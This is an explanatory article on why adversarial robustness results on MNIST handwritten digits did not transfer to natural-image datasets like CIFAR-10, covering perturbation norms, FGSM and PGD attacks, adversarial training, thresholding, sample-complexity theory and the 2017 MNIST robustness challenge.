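# Why robustness to adversarial examples on MNIST did not carry over to natural images

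## What are MNIST and adversarial examples?

MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. The classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that labels each image with a digit from 0 to 9. From 2013 onward, MNIST was the usual first test for defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that a classifier gets them wrong. Some of those defenses worked very well on digits but poorly on photographs. This gap matters beyond digit recognition because people who test a safety claim on one dataset usually want to rely on it elsewhere.

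### Images as lists of numbers

An MNIST image has 28 rows of 28 pixels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an encoding in which each pixel becomes a number between 0 (empty background) and 1 (full ink), and joining the rows end to end gives a list of 784 numbers. Most of these numbers are at or near 0 or 1.

The usual next, harder dataset is CIFAR-10, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training of robust networks, still uses as a benchmark. It contains 60,000 color photographs of objects and animals, 6,000 for each of ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so the list grows to 3,072 numbers. The bigger difference from MNIST is that fur, shadow and grass take every brightness between the extremes, and no simple rule on a single pixel separates the animal from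 the background.

### Small changes that mislead a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on small MNIST networks and on AlexNet, a large network for photographs. Random noise is unlikely to produce such damaging changes. On MNIST, changes found by search, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though it made them hardly readable.

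In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the alteration. Most research has studied a narrower case, in which the attacker starts from a clean test image and may change it only up to a limit. Nobody has labeled the altered images, so experimenters reuse the original image's label, and the limit is meant to ensure that this label is still correct. Goodfellow calls this setup a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but does not model how real attackers behave.

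The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. It needs a way to measure the size of a change, and the literature uses four. If δ is the list of changes, one entry per pixel value, then:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries that differ from zero;
- ℓ1 is the sum of their absolute values;
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares;
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value among them.

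Suppose an attacker darkens one pixel of a digit by 0.4, brightens another by 0.3 and leaves the other 782 unchanged. The change measures 2 in ℓ0, 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 (the square root of 0.16 + 0.09) and 0.4 in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 rules out this change but allows a shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels, which is far larger by every other measure. The table compares these two changes with some that Goodfellow measured on real digits.

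| Change to an MNIST image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.4 and 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every pixel, by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Random noise of at most 0.3 (Goodfellow) | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Between a 4 and a 9, closest pair in ℓ2 (Goodfellow) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Between a 4 and a 9, closest pair in ℓ∞ (Goodfellow) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |

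Adding a stroke of ink can turn a 4 into a 9 by changing a modest number of pixels almost completely. Measured by ℓ2, this change is smaller than noise that leaves the digit a 4. Measured by ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel, the stroke is larger than the noise. Goodfellow recommends ℓ∞ because limiting it prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change on one stroke, and most work on MNIST uses it.

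The budget and norm are part of a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, including a maximum distance from the original input. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, and a black-box attacker does not. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) separates black-box attackers who can query the model from those who know only how its owner trained it. Even attackers who can't query the model can do harm, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network often fools another. The attacker can therefore build a substitute network and attack that.

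Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on the percentage the classifier would label correctly under every possible attack within the budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on that percentage, because it counts only the images for which someone has proved that no change within the budget makes the classifier's label wrong.

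### How attacks and adversarial training work

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while the standard attacks keep θ fixed and adjust x to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss and how fast the loss rises.

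Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction should increase the network's loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that this crude step works because networks behave almost linearly. Take a linear score with 784 weights of average size 0.01. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worse direction moves the score by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784, or 1.96, although no pixel has changed by more than a quarter of its range. The total change grows with the number of inputs. With ε = 0.25, the method made a maxout network trained on MNIST misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

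Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point within the budget and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. Recomputing the gradient at each step matters where the loss surface bends, because the best direction at the original image may no longer be best halfway to the edge.

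Adversarial training uses such attacks as training material. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a changing pool of adversarial examples into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and on their FGSM versions, which cut the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, tried a related scheme on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues then wrote the whole task as one min-max problem:

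min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst permitted change to each image, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights for which even that change does little damage. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch.

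If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value of this expression would guarantee robustness, but PGD only approximates the maximum. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what gradient-based search can find, but other searches might find higher losses. PGD itself also becomes a stronger attack with more steps and restarts. The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

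### Gradient masking

A defense can also look strong because it stops the attacker's method from working. For example, a classifier might take one input, a brightness x between 0 and 1, and be meant to answer "dark" below 0.7 and "bright" above, but learn a boundary at 0.5 instead. If x is 0.4 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.2, every input within reach is truly dark, but the model labels those between 0.5 and 0.6 "bright".

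If the model outputs a probability of "bright" that climbs smoothly from 27% at 0.4 to 73% at 0.6, the gradient at 0.4 is positive, so FGSM steps to 0.6 and the attack succeeds. If the owner releases only the final answer, the output is flat around 0.4 and the gradient is zero. FGSM then does not move and the attack fails, although the model still gets 0.6 wrong. An attacker can fool the model by training a smooth copy of it, computing 0.6 on the copy and submitting that input to the original. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) uses a thought experiment of this kind to explain gradient masking, a term that Papernot and colleagues had introduced the year before.

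Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. The direct white-box attack succeeded on 10.12% of images, while examples transferred from a substitute network succeeded on 38.54%, although that attacker knew less. This is a warning sign, because extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. Tramèr and colleagues traced the effect to single-step training. The network can satisfy its training objective by making the loss curve sharply near each image, so that one gradient step points the wrong way. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, training at the full ε = 0.3 removed most of the discrepancy (0.91% for the direct attack against 1.31% for the transferred one), so masking does not explain every good result on digits.

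### Why researchers started with digits

Handwritten digits entered this research partly because they make an attack visible. Biggio and colleagues were interested in malware hidden in PDF files, where a reader cannot see what an attack has changed, so they used digits as an illustration. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library that grew out of this work, reproduces the example. A linear classifier learns to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack alters a 3 step by step until the classifier labels it a 7.

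Early work on defenses stayed with small datasets because adversarial training required so much computation. The MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues had as few as two hidden layers of 100 units, but their search for each adversarial example was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues give this as a reason why earlier researchers had experimented little with adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made such training practical for small networks, but large networks still needed a lot of computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used 50 machines in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote that all earlier work on defenses had used small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their network reached 74.5% accuracy against single-step attacks that could change each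 pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, but only 3.0% against an iterative attack with the same limit. Training on iterative examples, which would soon work well on MNIST, did not help.

High clean accuracy also made MNIST attractive for studying adversarial examples. Goodfellow recalls that few people were interested in adversarial examples while models usually made mistakes even on ordinary inputs. On MNIST, networks already misclassified only about 1% of clean images, so the attack caused nearly all the errors they made under attack.

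MNIST is still convenient for testing attacks. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) runs FGSM and PGD, with perturbation budgets up to 0.30, on a small MNIST network trained for just two passes through the data. Its PGD takes 20 steps of 0.01, so it can move a pixel at most 0.20 from its starting point. Unless the attack starts from a random point, it cannot use the full 0.30 budget, and the measured accuracy at that budget will be too high.

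### Where the budget of 0.3 came from

The usual ℓ∞ budget on MNIST is 0.3, a value that owes more to habit than to derivation. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 and explained in a footnote that MNIST images are "essentially binary", with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink". They argued that a classifier should therefore tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, which a shift of 0.25 in either direction spans, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Papernot and colleagues tried several budgets in early 2016, reported their main results at 0.3, and judged that the changes did not affect human recognition. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the manual for a widely used collection of attacks, also uses 0.3 in its sample sentence for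 reporting a result. Most likely, researchers raised the footnote's 0.25 slightly and then kept 0.3 so that results stayed comparable. The budget could not go much higher because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform gray.

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03, which *SORA* adopts as "similar to all previous works". Some papers use other values, such as *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which uses 0.1 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10. But the MNIST budget is regularly several times as large as the CIFAR-10 budget, and nearly ten times as large when both are set to their usual values.

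These budgets follow two different principles. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, want a change too small for people to notice yet large enough to fool the network. Goodfellow wants the largest change that preserves the class, whether or not anyone notices it. The photograph budget fits the first principle, but the digit budget of 0.3 can fit only the second, because a change of 76 out of 255 gray levels is plainly visible. Image size explains only part of the tenfold difference between the budgets. Papernot and colleagues observe that the same ε adds up to almost four times as much change when applied to 3,072 numbers instead of 784. The rest of the difference has to do with what a pixel represents in each kind of image.

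Mądry and colleagues found digits easier to defend than natural images, despite the larger budget. With the same method, their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy at 0.3, while their CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3% accuracy on clean images to 45.8% at 8/255. They hoped that larger networks and further work would close the gap. It was also possible that the MNIST result was largely due to the simplicity of the digits, in which case high robust accuracy on MNIST would be weak evidence that a defense works on natural images.

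## How does thresholding cancel small pixel changes?

Thresholding replaces every pixel below a cutoff with 0 and every other pixel with 1. On a handwritten digit, this removes most of the changes an attacker can make within a limit of 0.3 per pixel, because few pixels are close enough to the cutoff to cross it. Photographs have pixels at every brightness, so rounding them either leaves much of the attack in place or destroys the picture.

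### Which pixels can cross the cutoff

Take a cutoff of 0.5 and a budget of ε = 0.3. An attacker can raise a background pixel from 0 to 0.3, but thresholding turns it back into 0. The attacker can lower a pixel of full ink from 1 to 0.7, but thresholding turns it back into 1. A pixel with value x can change sides only if

|x − 0.5| ≤ ε

which here means that x lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6%, or about 47 of 784, lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The other roughly 737 pixels keep their thresholded value under any possible attack within the budget of 0.3. This protection is not gradient masking, even though thresholding makes the network's gradients useless, because an attacker who finds a way around the gradients still cannot move a pixel from 0 to 0.5.

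In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) made a similar count for classifiers with binary inputs. They found that 81% of the pixels in MNIST test images are exactly 0, so most of the protected pixels are empty background. They define "threshold exposure" as the number of thresholds within ε of an image's pixel values. With a single threshold at 0.5, this is the number of pixels that can cross the threshold. At ε = 0.15, it is 2.9% of the pixels, or about 23 per image.

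An exposure of zero means that no attack within the budget can change the classifier's input. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) gives the general rule that rounding removes any ℓ∞ change smaller than half the distance between neighboring levels. If every pixel starts as 0 or 1, rounding removes every change below 0.5. The paper attributes this protection to the rounding, not to anything the model has learned.

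In a real digit, an attack can push about 47 pixels across the cutoff. Thresholding increases the change at each of those pixels from at most 0.3 to 1, but it removes the change at all the others. The largest possible ℓ1 change therefore falls from 235 to about 47.

Flipping 47 pixels could still matter, because the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's measurements differ by only 21.7 in ℓ1. But the attacker cannot choose where these pixels are. Gray pixels lie mostly along the edges of strokes, so flipping them makes strokes thicker or thinner and rarely adds a new one. Whether this changes the predicted label depends on the classifier. When Tramèr and colleagues put a threshold in front of an ordinary network, an iterative white-box attack still caused an error rate of up to 11.4%.

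Coutinho and colleagues show how low exposure can lead to a proof of robustness for one simple kind of classifier. The classifier divides the binary image into groups of pixels, looks up whether each group's pattern occurred in the training images of a class, and chooses the class with the most matches. If the attacker can alter q groups, the leading class can lose at most q matches and a rival can gain at most q, so the answer cannot change if the leading class is ahead by more than 2q.

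Thresholding helps only against attackers who must keep each change small. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget can turn a background pixel from 0 to 1, and no cutoff undoes that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore suggests that ℓ0 changes may deserve closer study than ℓ∞ changes for tasks with binary features.

### Why the budget has to stay below 0.5

On MNIST digits, the share of pixels an attacker can push across the threshold grows slowly with the perturbation budget ε, from 2.9% at ε = 0.15 to 6% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5 the share jumps to 100%, and the attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%.

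This limit holds for every classifier, so no ℓ∞ defense can do better than thresholding on images made only of 0s and 1s. Thresholding stops every attack with a budget below 0.5, and no defense works at 0.5 or above.

Reviewers can also use this limit to check published results quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defense with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 and treated that figure as a clear sign of gradient masking. Gray images that fool the classifier exist at this ε, so the attack used in the evaluation must have failed to find them.

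### What rounding does to photographs

Thresholding is the simplest case of rounding each pixel to one of k evenly spaced levels. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write this operation as

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With k = 2, the levels are 0 and 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. With k = 8, the levels are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with seven cutoffs halfway between them.

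Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the pixel values of photographs lie evenly between 0 and 1. Around each of the k − 1 cutoffs is a strip of width 2ε in which the attacker can push a pixel across. As long as these strips do not overlap, the share of pixel values that can move to another level is

2ε(k − 1)

and each of them jumps by 1/(k − 1). The table gives both figures for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

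| Levels (k) | Share of values that can change level | Size of each jump | Jump compared with ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 1.00 | 32 times |
| 4 | 19% | 0.33 | 11 times |
| 8 | 44% | 0.14 | 4.6 times |
| 16 | 94% | 0.07 | 2.1 times |

From 17 levels on, the strips cover the whole range and the attacker can move every pixel to another level.

With two levels, the share of values within the attacker's reach is 6%, the same as for digits at a budget of 0.3, but only because the photograph's budget is about a tenth as large. At 0.3, two-level rounding would leave 60% of evenly spread values within reach. The bigger problem with two levels is the information they lose. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images whose value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding turns both into 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. Digits lose very little from rounding.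 The classifiers that Coutinho and colleagues tested on MNIST had clean accuracies between 94.5% and 95.0%, whether they used one threshold per pixel or six.

Adding levels preserves more of a photograph, but it also lets more pixels change. If pixel values are evenly spread, the share of values that can change multiplied by the size of each jump is 2ε, however many levels there are. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values, this allows a total change of about 193 after rounding, compared with 96 without it. But an attacker usually needs each pixel to move in a particular direction, and a pixel just below a cutoff can only jump up. On average, this halves the total to 96, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore concentrates the attack on fewer pixels without reducing its total size.

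*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for random rounding, in which a pixel 30% of the way from one level to the next is rounded up 30% of the time. The expected difference between the rounded clean image and the rounded attacked image equals the attacker's change, regardless of the number of levels.

Chen and colleagues explain that rounding levels should be far enough apart that an attacker cannot push a pixel from one to the next, but close enough together to represent the image. Both are possible only if the pixels already cluster around a few widely separated values. For idealized images of this kind, they prove that if the rounding levels are within ν of the true cluster centers, and the classifier applied after rounding withstands changes of size ν, then the two together withstand changes of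 up to 5ν.

Even on digits, the position of the thresholds matters as well as their number. Coutinho and colleagues calculate that, with evenly spaced thresholds and a budget of 0.15, 2.9% of MNIST pixels can change code if there is one threshold, 6.1% if there are two and 10.3% if there are four. With six thresholds, 100% can change, because the lowest threshold is at 1/7, or about 0.143, which every background pixel can reach. Placing thresholds where the training values are densest can make a classifier vulnerable even to random noise. Noise of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of one such classifier from 95.20% to 10.12%.

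*Dithering Defense* (2026) illustrates the trade-off on photographs, using rounding that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbors. Rounding to three levels preserved accuracy and stopped the attack, while two levels destroyed the image's content and 20 let the attack survive. The result for three levels is encouraging, but success against particular attacks is weaker evidence than the pixel count on digits, because the pixel count covers every attack within the budget.

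### Why robust learning can need more data

Training a robust classifier for photographs is hard even without rounding, and the pixel count does not explain why. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the training sets may be too small. The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit even the attacked training images, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On MNIST, the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images was small.

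A single training example is enough for high clean accuracy in two artificial classification problems, one with continuous values and one with binary values. The number needed for high robust accuracy differs greatly between the two.

In the Gaussian model, an example is a list of d numbers with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The class pattern θ\* is a fixed list with Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Each example is the pattern, multiplied by the label, plus noise:

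x = yθ\* + σg

Here g is a list of independent standard normal values and σ sets the amount of noise. In the theorems below, c, c₁ and c₂ are constants that can differ between theorems.

By Theorem 4, if σ ≤ c·d^(1/4), one training example is enough to learn a linear classifier that, with high probability, is wrong on at most 1% of new examples. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get the weights, w = yx. To classify a new example, it multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and takes the sign of the sum. For large d, the noise in each number can be much larger than the pattern. But the pattern contributes about d to the sum, while the noise partly cancels and contributes only about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d at the permitted noise level.

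The noise in the weights does little to identify the class, but an attacker can exploit it. Shifting every number by ε in the harmful direction lowers the sum by ε times the total absolute size of the weights. With one training example and large d, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the attack lowers the sum by roughly εσd. This drop exceeds the pattern's contribution of d once ε is larger than about 1/σ, a limit that shrinks as d grows.

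More examples reduce this weakness. Averaging n of them cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the attack then lowers the sum by about εσd/√n. This is less than d when n is larger than ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d at the highest permitted noise level. Theorem 5 makes the argument exact. The averaged classifier has at most 1% robust error if

n ≥ c₂ε²√d, for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼

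and a single example is enough for smaller budgets.

Theorem 6 shows that no other method can do much better. If θ\* is itself random, with independent standard normal entries, σ = c₁·d^(1/4), and

n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d

then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), barely better than tossing a coin. In the proof, the attacker works out the best estimate of the pattern that the training examples allow. When there are few examples, every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. To anyone who has only the training data, the two classes now look the same. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so a larger or better designed network does not help. The factor log d appears because the attacker has to cancel even the largest of the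 d entries.

For a fixed budget, robust learning in this model therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and the logarithm. √d is 28 for an MNIST image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

### Why a threshold removes this need on binary data

In the Bernoulli model, every entry of the pattern θ\* is +1 or −1, and so is every pixel. Each pixel of an example is chosen independently:

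xᵢ = yθ\*ᵢ with probability ½ + τ, and −yθ\*ᵢ with probability ½ − τ

When τ is small, a single pixel gives little information about the class. Theorem 8 corresponds to Theorem 4 and shows that if τ ≥ c·d^(−1/4), the weights w = yx from one example give at most 1% error on clean data, with high probability. For d = 784 pixels, the constants in the proof require τ to be at least about 0.23, so each pixel must match its class pattern at least 73% of the time.

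Linear classifiers are still easy to attack. Theorem 9 sets τ = c₁·d^(−1/4) and considers budgets below 3τ. For any γ between 0 and ½, a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½ − γ if it learned from

n ≤ c₂ε²γ²d / log(d/γ)

examples. This seems to grow faster with d than the Gaussian requirement, but the budgets in question shrink along with τ. When ε is proportional to d^(−1/4), ε²d is proportional to √d, so the need for data grows at about the same rate in both models. For budgets above 3τ, more data cannot solve the problem, because every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six.

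Suppose 60% of an image's 784 pixels match the pattern of its class, and a linear classifier has learned that pattern perfectly. It adds 1 for each of the 470 matching pixels and subtracts 1 for each of the other 314, for a total of 156. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.6 weakens every matching pixel from 1 to 0.4. The matching pixels then contribute only 188, so the total falls to −126 and the classifier gets the answer wrong. A threshold at 0 turns each 0.4 back into 1 and restores the total of 156. The linear classifier fails because it counts 0.4 as weak evidence for the class, although in this model a value of 0.4 can come only from an attacker.

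Theorem 10 combines the threshold with the weights learned from one example. Under the same condition on τ as Theorem 8, the robust error is at most 1% for any budget ε < 1. A change smaller than 1 cannot move a pixel from −1 or +1 past 0, so thresholding recovers the original image exactly, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

These budgets are twice as large as they would be for MNIST, because the scale here runs from −1 to 1 and MNIST's runs from 0 to 1. The threshold at 0 corresponds to 0.5 on the MNIST scale, and the attack of 0.6 in the example corresponds to the usual 0.3. The condition ε < 1 becomes ε < 0.5, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image gray. Gaussian data has no empty range for a threshold, since values close to any cutoff are common.

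Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that many of the successful defenses on MNIST work by thresholding. In their experiments, adding a threshold layer helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### What the simplified models leave out

The Bernoulli model makes digits look easier to defend than they are. Its images are exactly binary, while an MNIST image has about 47 pixels that can cross the cutoff at the usual perturbation budget. The model has two classes with opposite patterns, as if every digit were either a 3 or the photographic negative of a 3. Real digits have ten classes that share most of their background, and people write each digit in many ways. The model also samples each pixel independently, although real strokes are continuous.

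The Gaussian model may make photographs look harder than they are. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may contain much less noise than the model does. Their lower bound also applies to algorithms that must work for almost any pattern θ\*, while a practical algorithm only has to work for patterns that occur in real images. A network designed with some knowledge of those patterns could need fewer examples.

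The theorem is also limited by the size of its constants. At noise levels where the paper proves that one example is enough for 1% clean error, its lower bound for robust learning is less than one example for images the size of MNIST's (784 numbers) or CIFAR-10's (3,072). The theorem therefore shows how the need for data grows with image size, but not how many photographs a robust CIFAR-10 classifier requires.

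*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 77 papers on data and robustness, describes MNIST as closer to the Bernoulli model and CIFAR-10 as closer to the Gaussian one. It also warns that most theory in this area relies on simple artificial data with unrealistic assumptions. The comparison is more convincing for MNIST, because the pixel counts support it directly. For CIFAR-10, the large difference between robust accuracy on training and test images is consistent with a shortage of data, but it does not show that photographs behave like Gaussian noise around a fixed pattern.

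More data might not remove every disadvantage of robust training either. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares the clean test loss of robust and ordinary training for linear classifiers on Gaussian and Bernoulli data. In the Gaussian case, if the perturbation budget is smaller than every nonzero entry of the class pattern, the difference between the two losses first grows with more examples and eventually shrinks. If the budget is larger than every entry, the difference keeps growing toward a fixed limit as examples are added.

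## What did the 2017 MNIST challenge show?

The 2017 MNIST challenge was a public contest to fool one adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues had measured the network's robust accuracy at 89.3% and asked other researchers to find stronger attacks. Over almost four years, the best attack with full access to the weights lowered that figure only to 88.00%. The original claim was therefore nearly correct, but it covered only one kind of change to images of handwritten digits. It gave little reason to expect similar robustness on photographs, where the same training method had reached only 45.8%.

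### The network and its reported accuracy

The challenge network is small, and Mądry and colleagues adapted its design from a tutorial. The first convolutional layer slides 32 small filters across the image, and the second applies 64 filters to the result. After each of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest of every four neighboring values. A layer of 1,024 units then combines the remaining values into ten scores, one for each digit.

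With ordinary training, a network of this design classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Training it against 40-step PGD raised its accuracy under FGSM to 95.6%. PGD attacks lowered accuracy further, to 93.2% with a single run of 40 steps, 91.8% with a single run of 100 steps, and 90.4% with 40 steps restarted from 20 random points. Combining 100 steps with 20 restarts gave 89.3%, the lowest accuracy the paper reports for the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.3.

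The CIFAR-10 network was much larger and trained against a seven-step PGD attack. It reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255. Robust training also reduced clean accuracy more on photographs, from 95.2% to 87.3%, than on digits, from 99.2% to 98.8%.

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their findings suggested "secure neural networks are within reach", and presented the challenge as a way to support that claim. But they called the robustness of their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, "still far from satisfactory". In the slides for a talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put the invitation more bluntly: "Break our model, because we couldn't." They also warned that they had checked their attacks only against other gradient-based methods, so much better attacks might exist.

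### How the contest worked

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the training code and the network's architecture on the challenge's web page but kept the weights and the random seed secret, so entrants could not compute gradients on the network they had to fool. They could train as many similar networks as they liked, and could download two that were already trained, one normally and one adversarially.

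The organizers also published a SHA-256 hash of the file that held the secret weights. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and nobody knows how to make a different file that gives the same string. Anyone could check the file against the hash once it was public, so the organizers could not switch to another network after seeing the attacks.

Each entry was an altered copy of the whole MNIST test set, a table of 10,000 rows with 784 pixel values each. Every value had to stay between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of the original. Entrants emailed the file to the organizers, who checked that the values were within the limits, ran the secret network on it and sent back the accuracy and all 10,000 predictions. A valid attack that beat every earlier one went to the top of the leaderboard.

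The challenge avoided two common weaknesses of robustness tests. Researchers who propose a defense usually choose the attacks used to test it, and have little reason to look hard for one that succeeds. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the report on a later contest, points out that a model may seem robust only because the attacks used on it fail for trivial reasons such as gradient masking. In the MNIST challenge, outsiders chose the attacks and gained recognition by succeeding. Their scores were also directly comparable, because they all attacked the same network on the same images with the same limit on perturbation size.

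### Attacks without the weights

The black-box stage opened on 28 June 2017 with a few standard attacks entered by the organizers for comparison. The best of them, FGSM computed on the normally trained public network, left the secret network with 96.08% accuracy. Florian Tramèr lowered this to 94.36% the next day by computing FGSM on a network with a different architecture. On 5 July he reached 93.54% by running PGD against three copies that he had adversarially trained independently of each other. An image that fools several copies is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

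The best entry arrived on 25 September and reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 92.76%. It used AdvGAN, the method from *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), which trains a second neural network to alter images so that the first misclassifies them. In that paper's black-box tests on other MNIST networks, AdvGAN succeeded on more than 90% of images. The challenge network misclassified 724 of the 10,000 altered images, and it would probably have misclassified about 120 of those without any attack.

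The organizers had planned to release the weights after about two months. Interest grew, so they extended the deadline to 15 October and released the weights on 19 October 2017.

Hiding the weights had made the network look more robust than it was, partly because the entrants could not query it freely. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) tested an attacker who can submit an image, see the loss and try again. The attack, SignHunter, starts by moving every pixel up or down by ε in a random pattern. It then tries reversing the direction for the whole image, for each half, for each quarter and so on, keeping each reversal that raises the loss. With at most 5,000 queries per image, it reduced the network's accuracy to 91.47%, and its successful attacks took 233 queries on average.

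### Attacks with the weights

On 6 November 2017 the organizers opened a white-box leaderboard for the released network. The network kept 96.36% accuracy under their own FGSM attack, 92.52% under a single run of 100-step PGD, and 89.62% under the same PGD attack with 50 random restarts. The last figure is slightly higher than the paper's 89.3%, even though the paper used only 20 restarts, presumably because the two figures come from different training runs of the same design.

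Later entries lowered the score in small steps. It fell to 88.79% in August 2018, 88.42% in February 2019, 88.13% in February 2020 and 88.00% on 30 August 2021, with an entry called Guided Local Attack. The organizers stopped accepting submissions on 3 May 2022. From the first 89.62% to the last 88.00%, the new attacks added 162 misclassified images out of 10,000, fewer than the 290 added by going from one run of PGD to 50.

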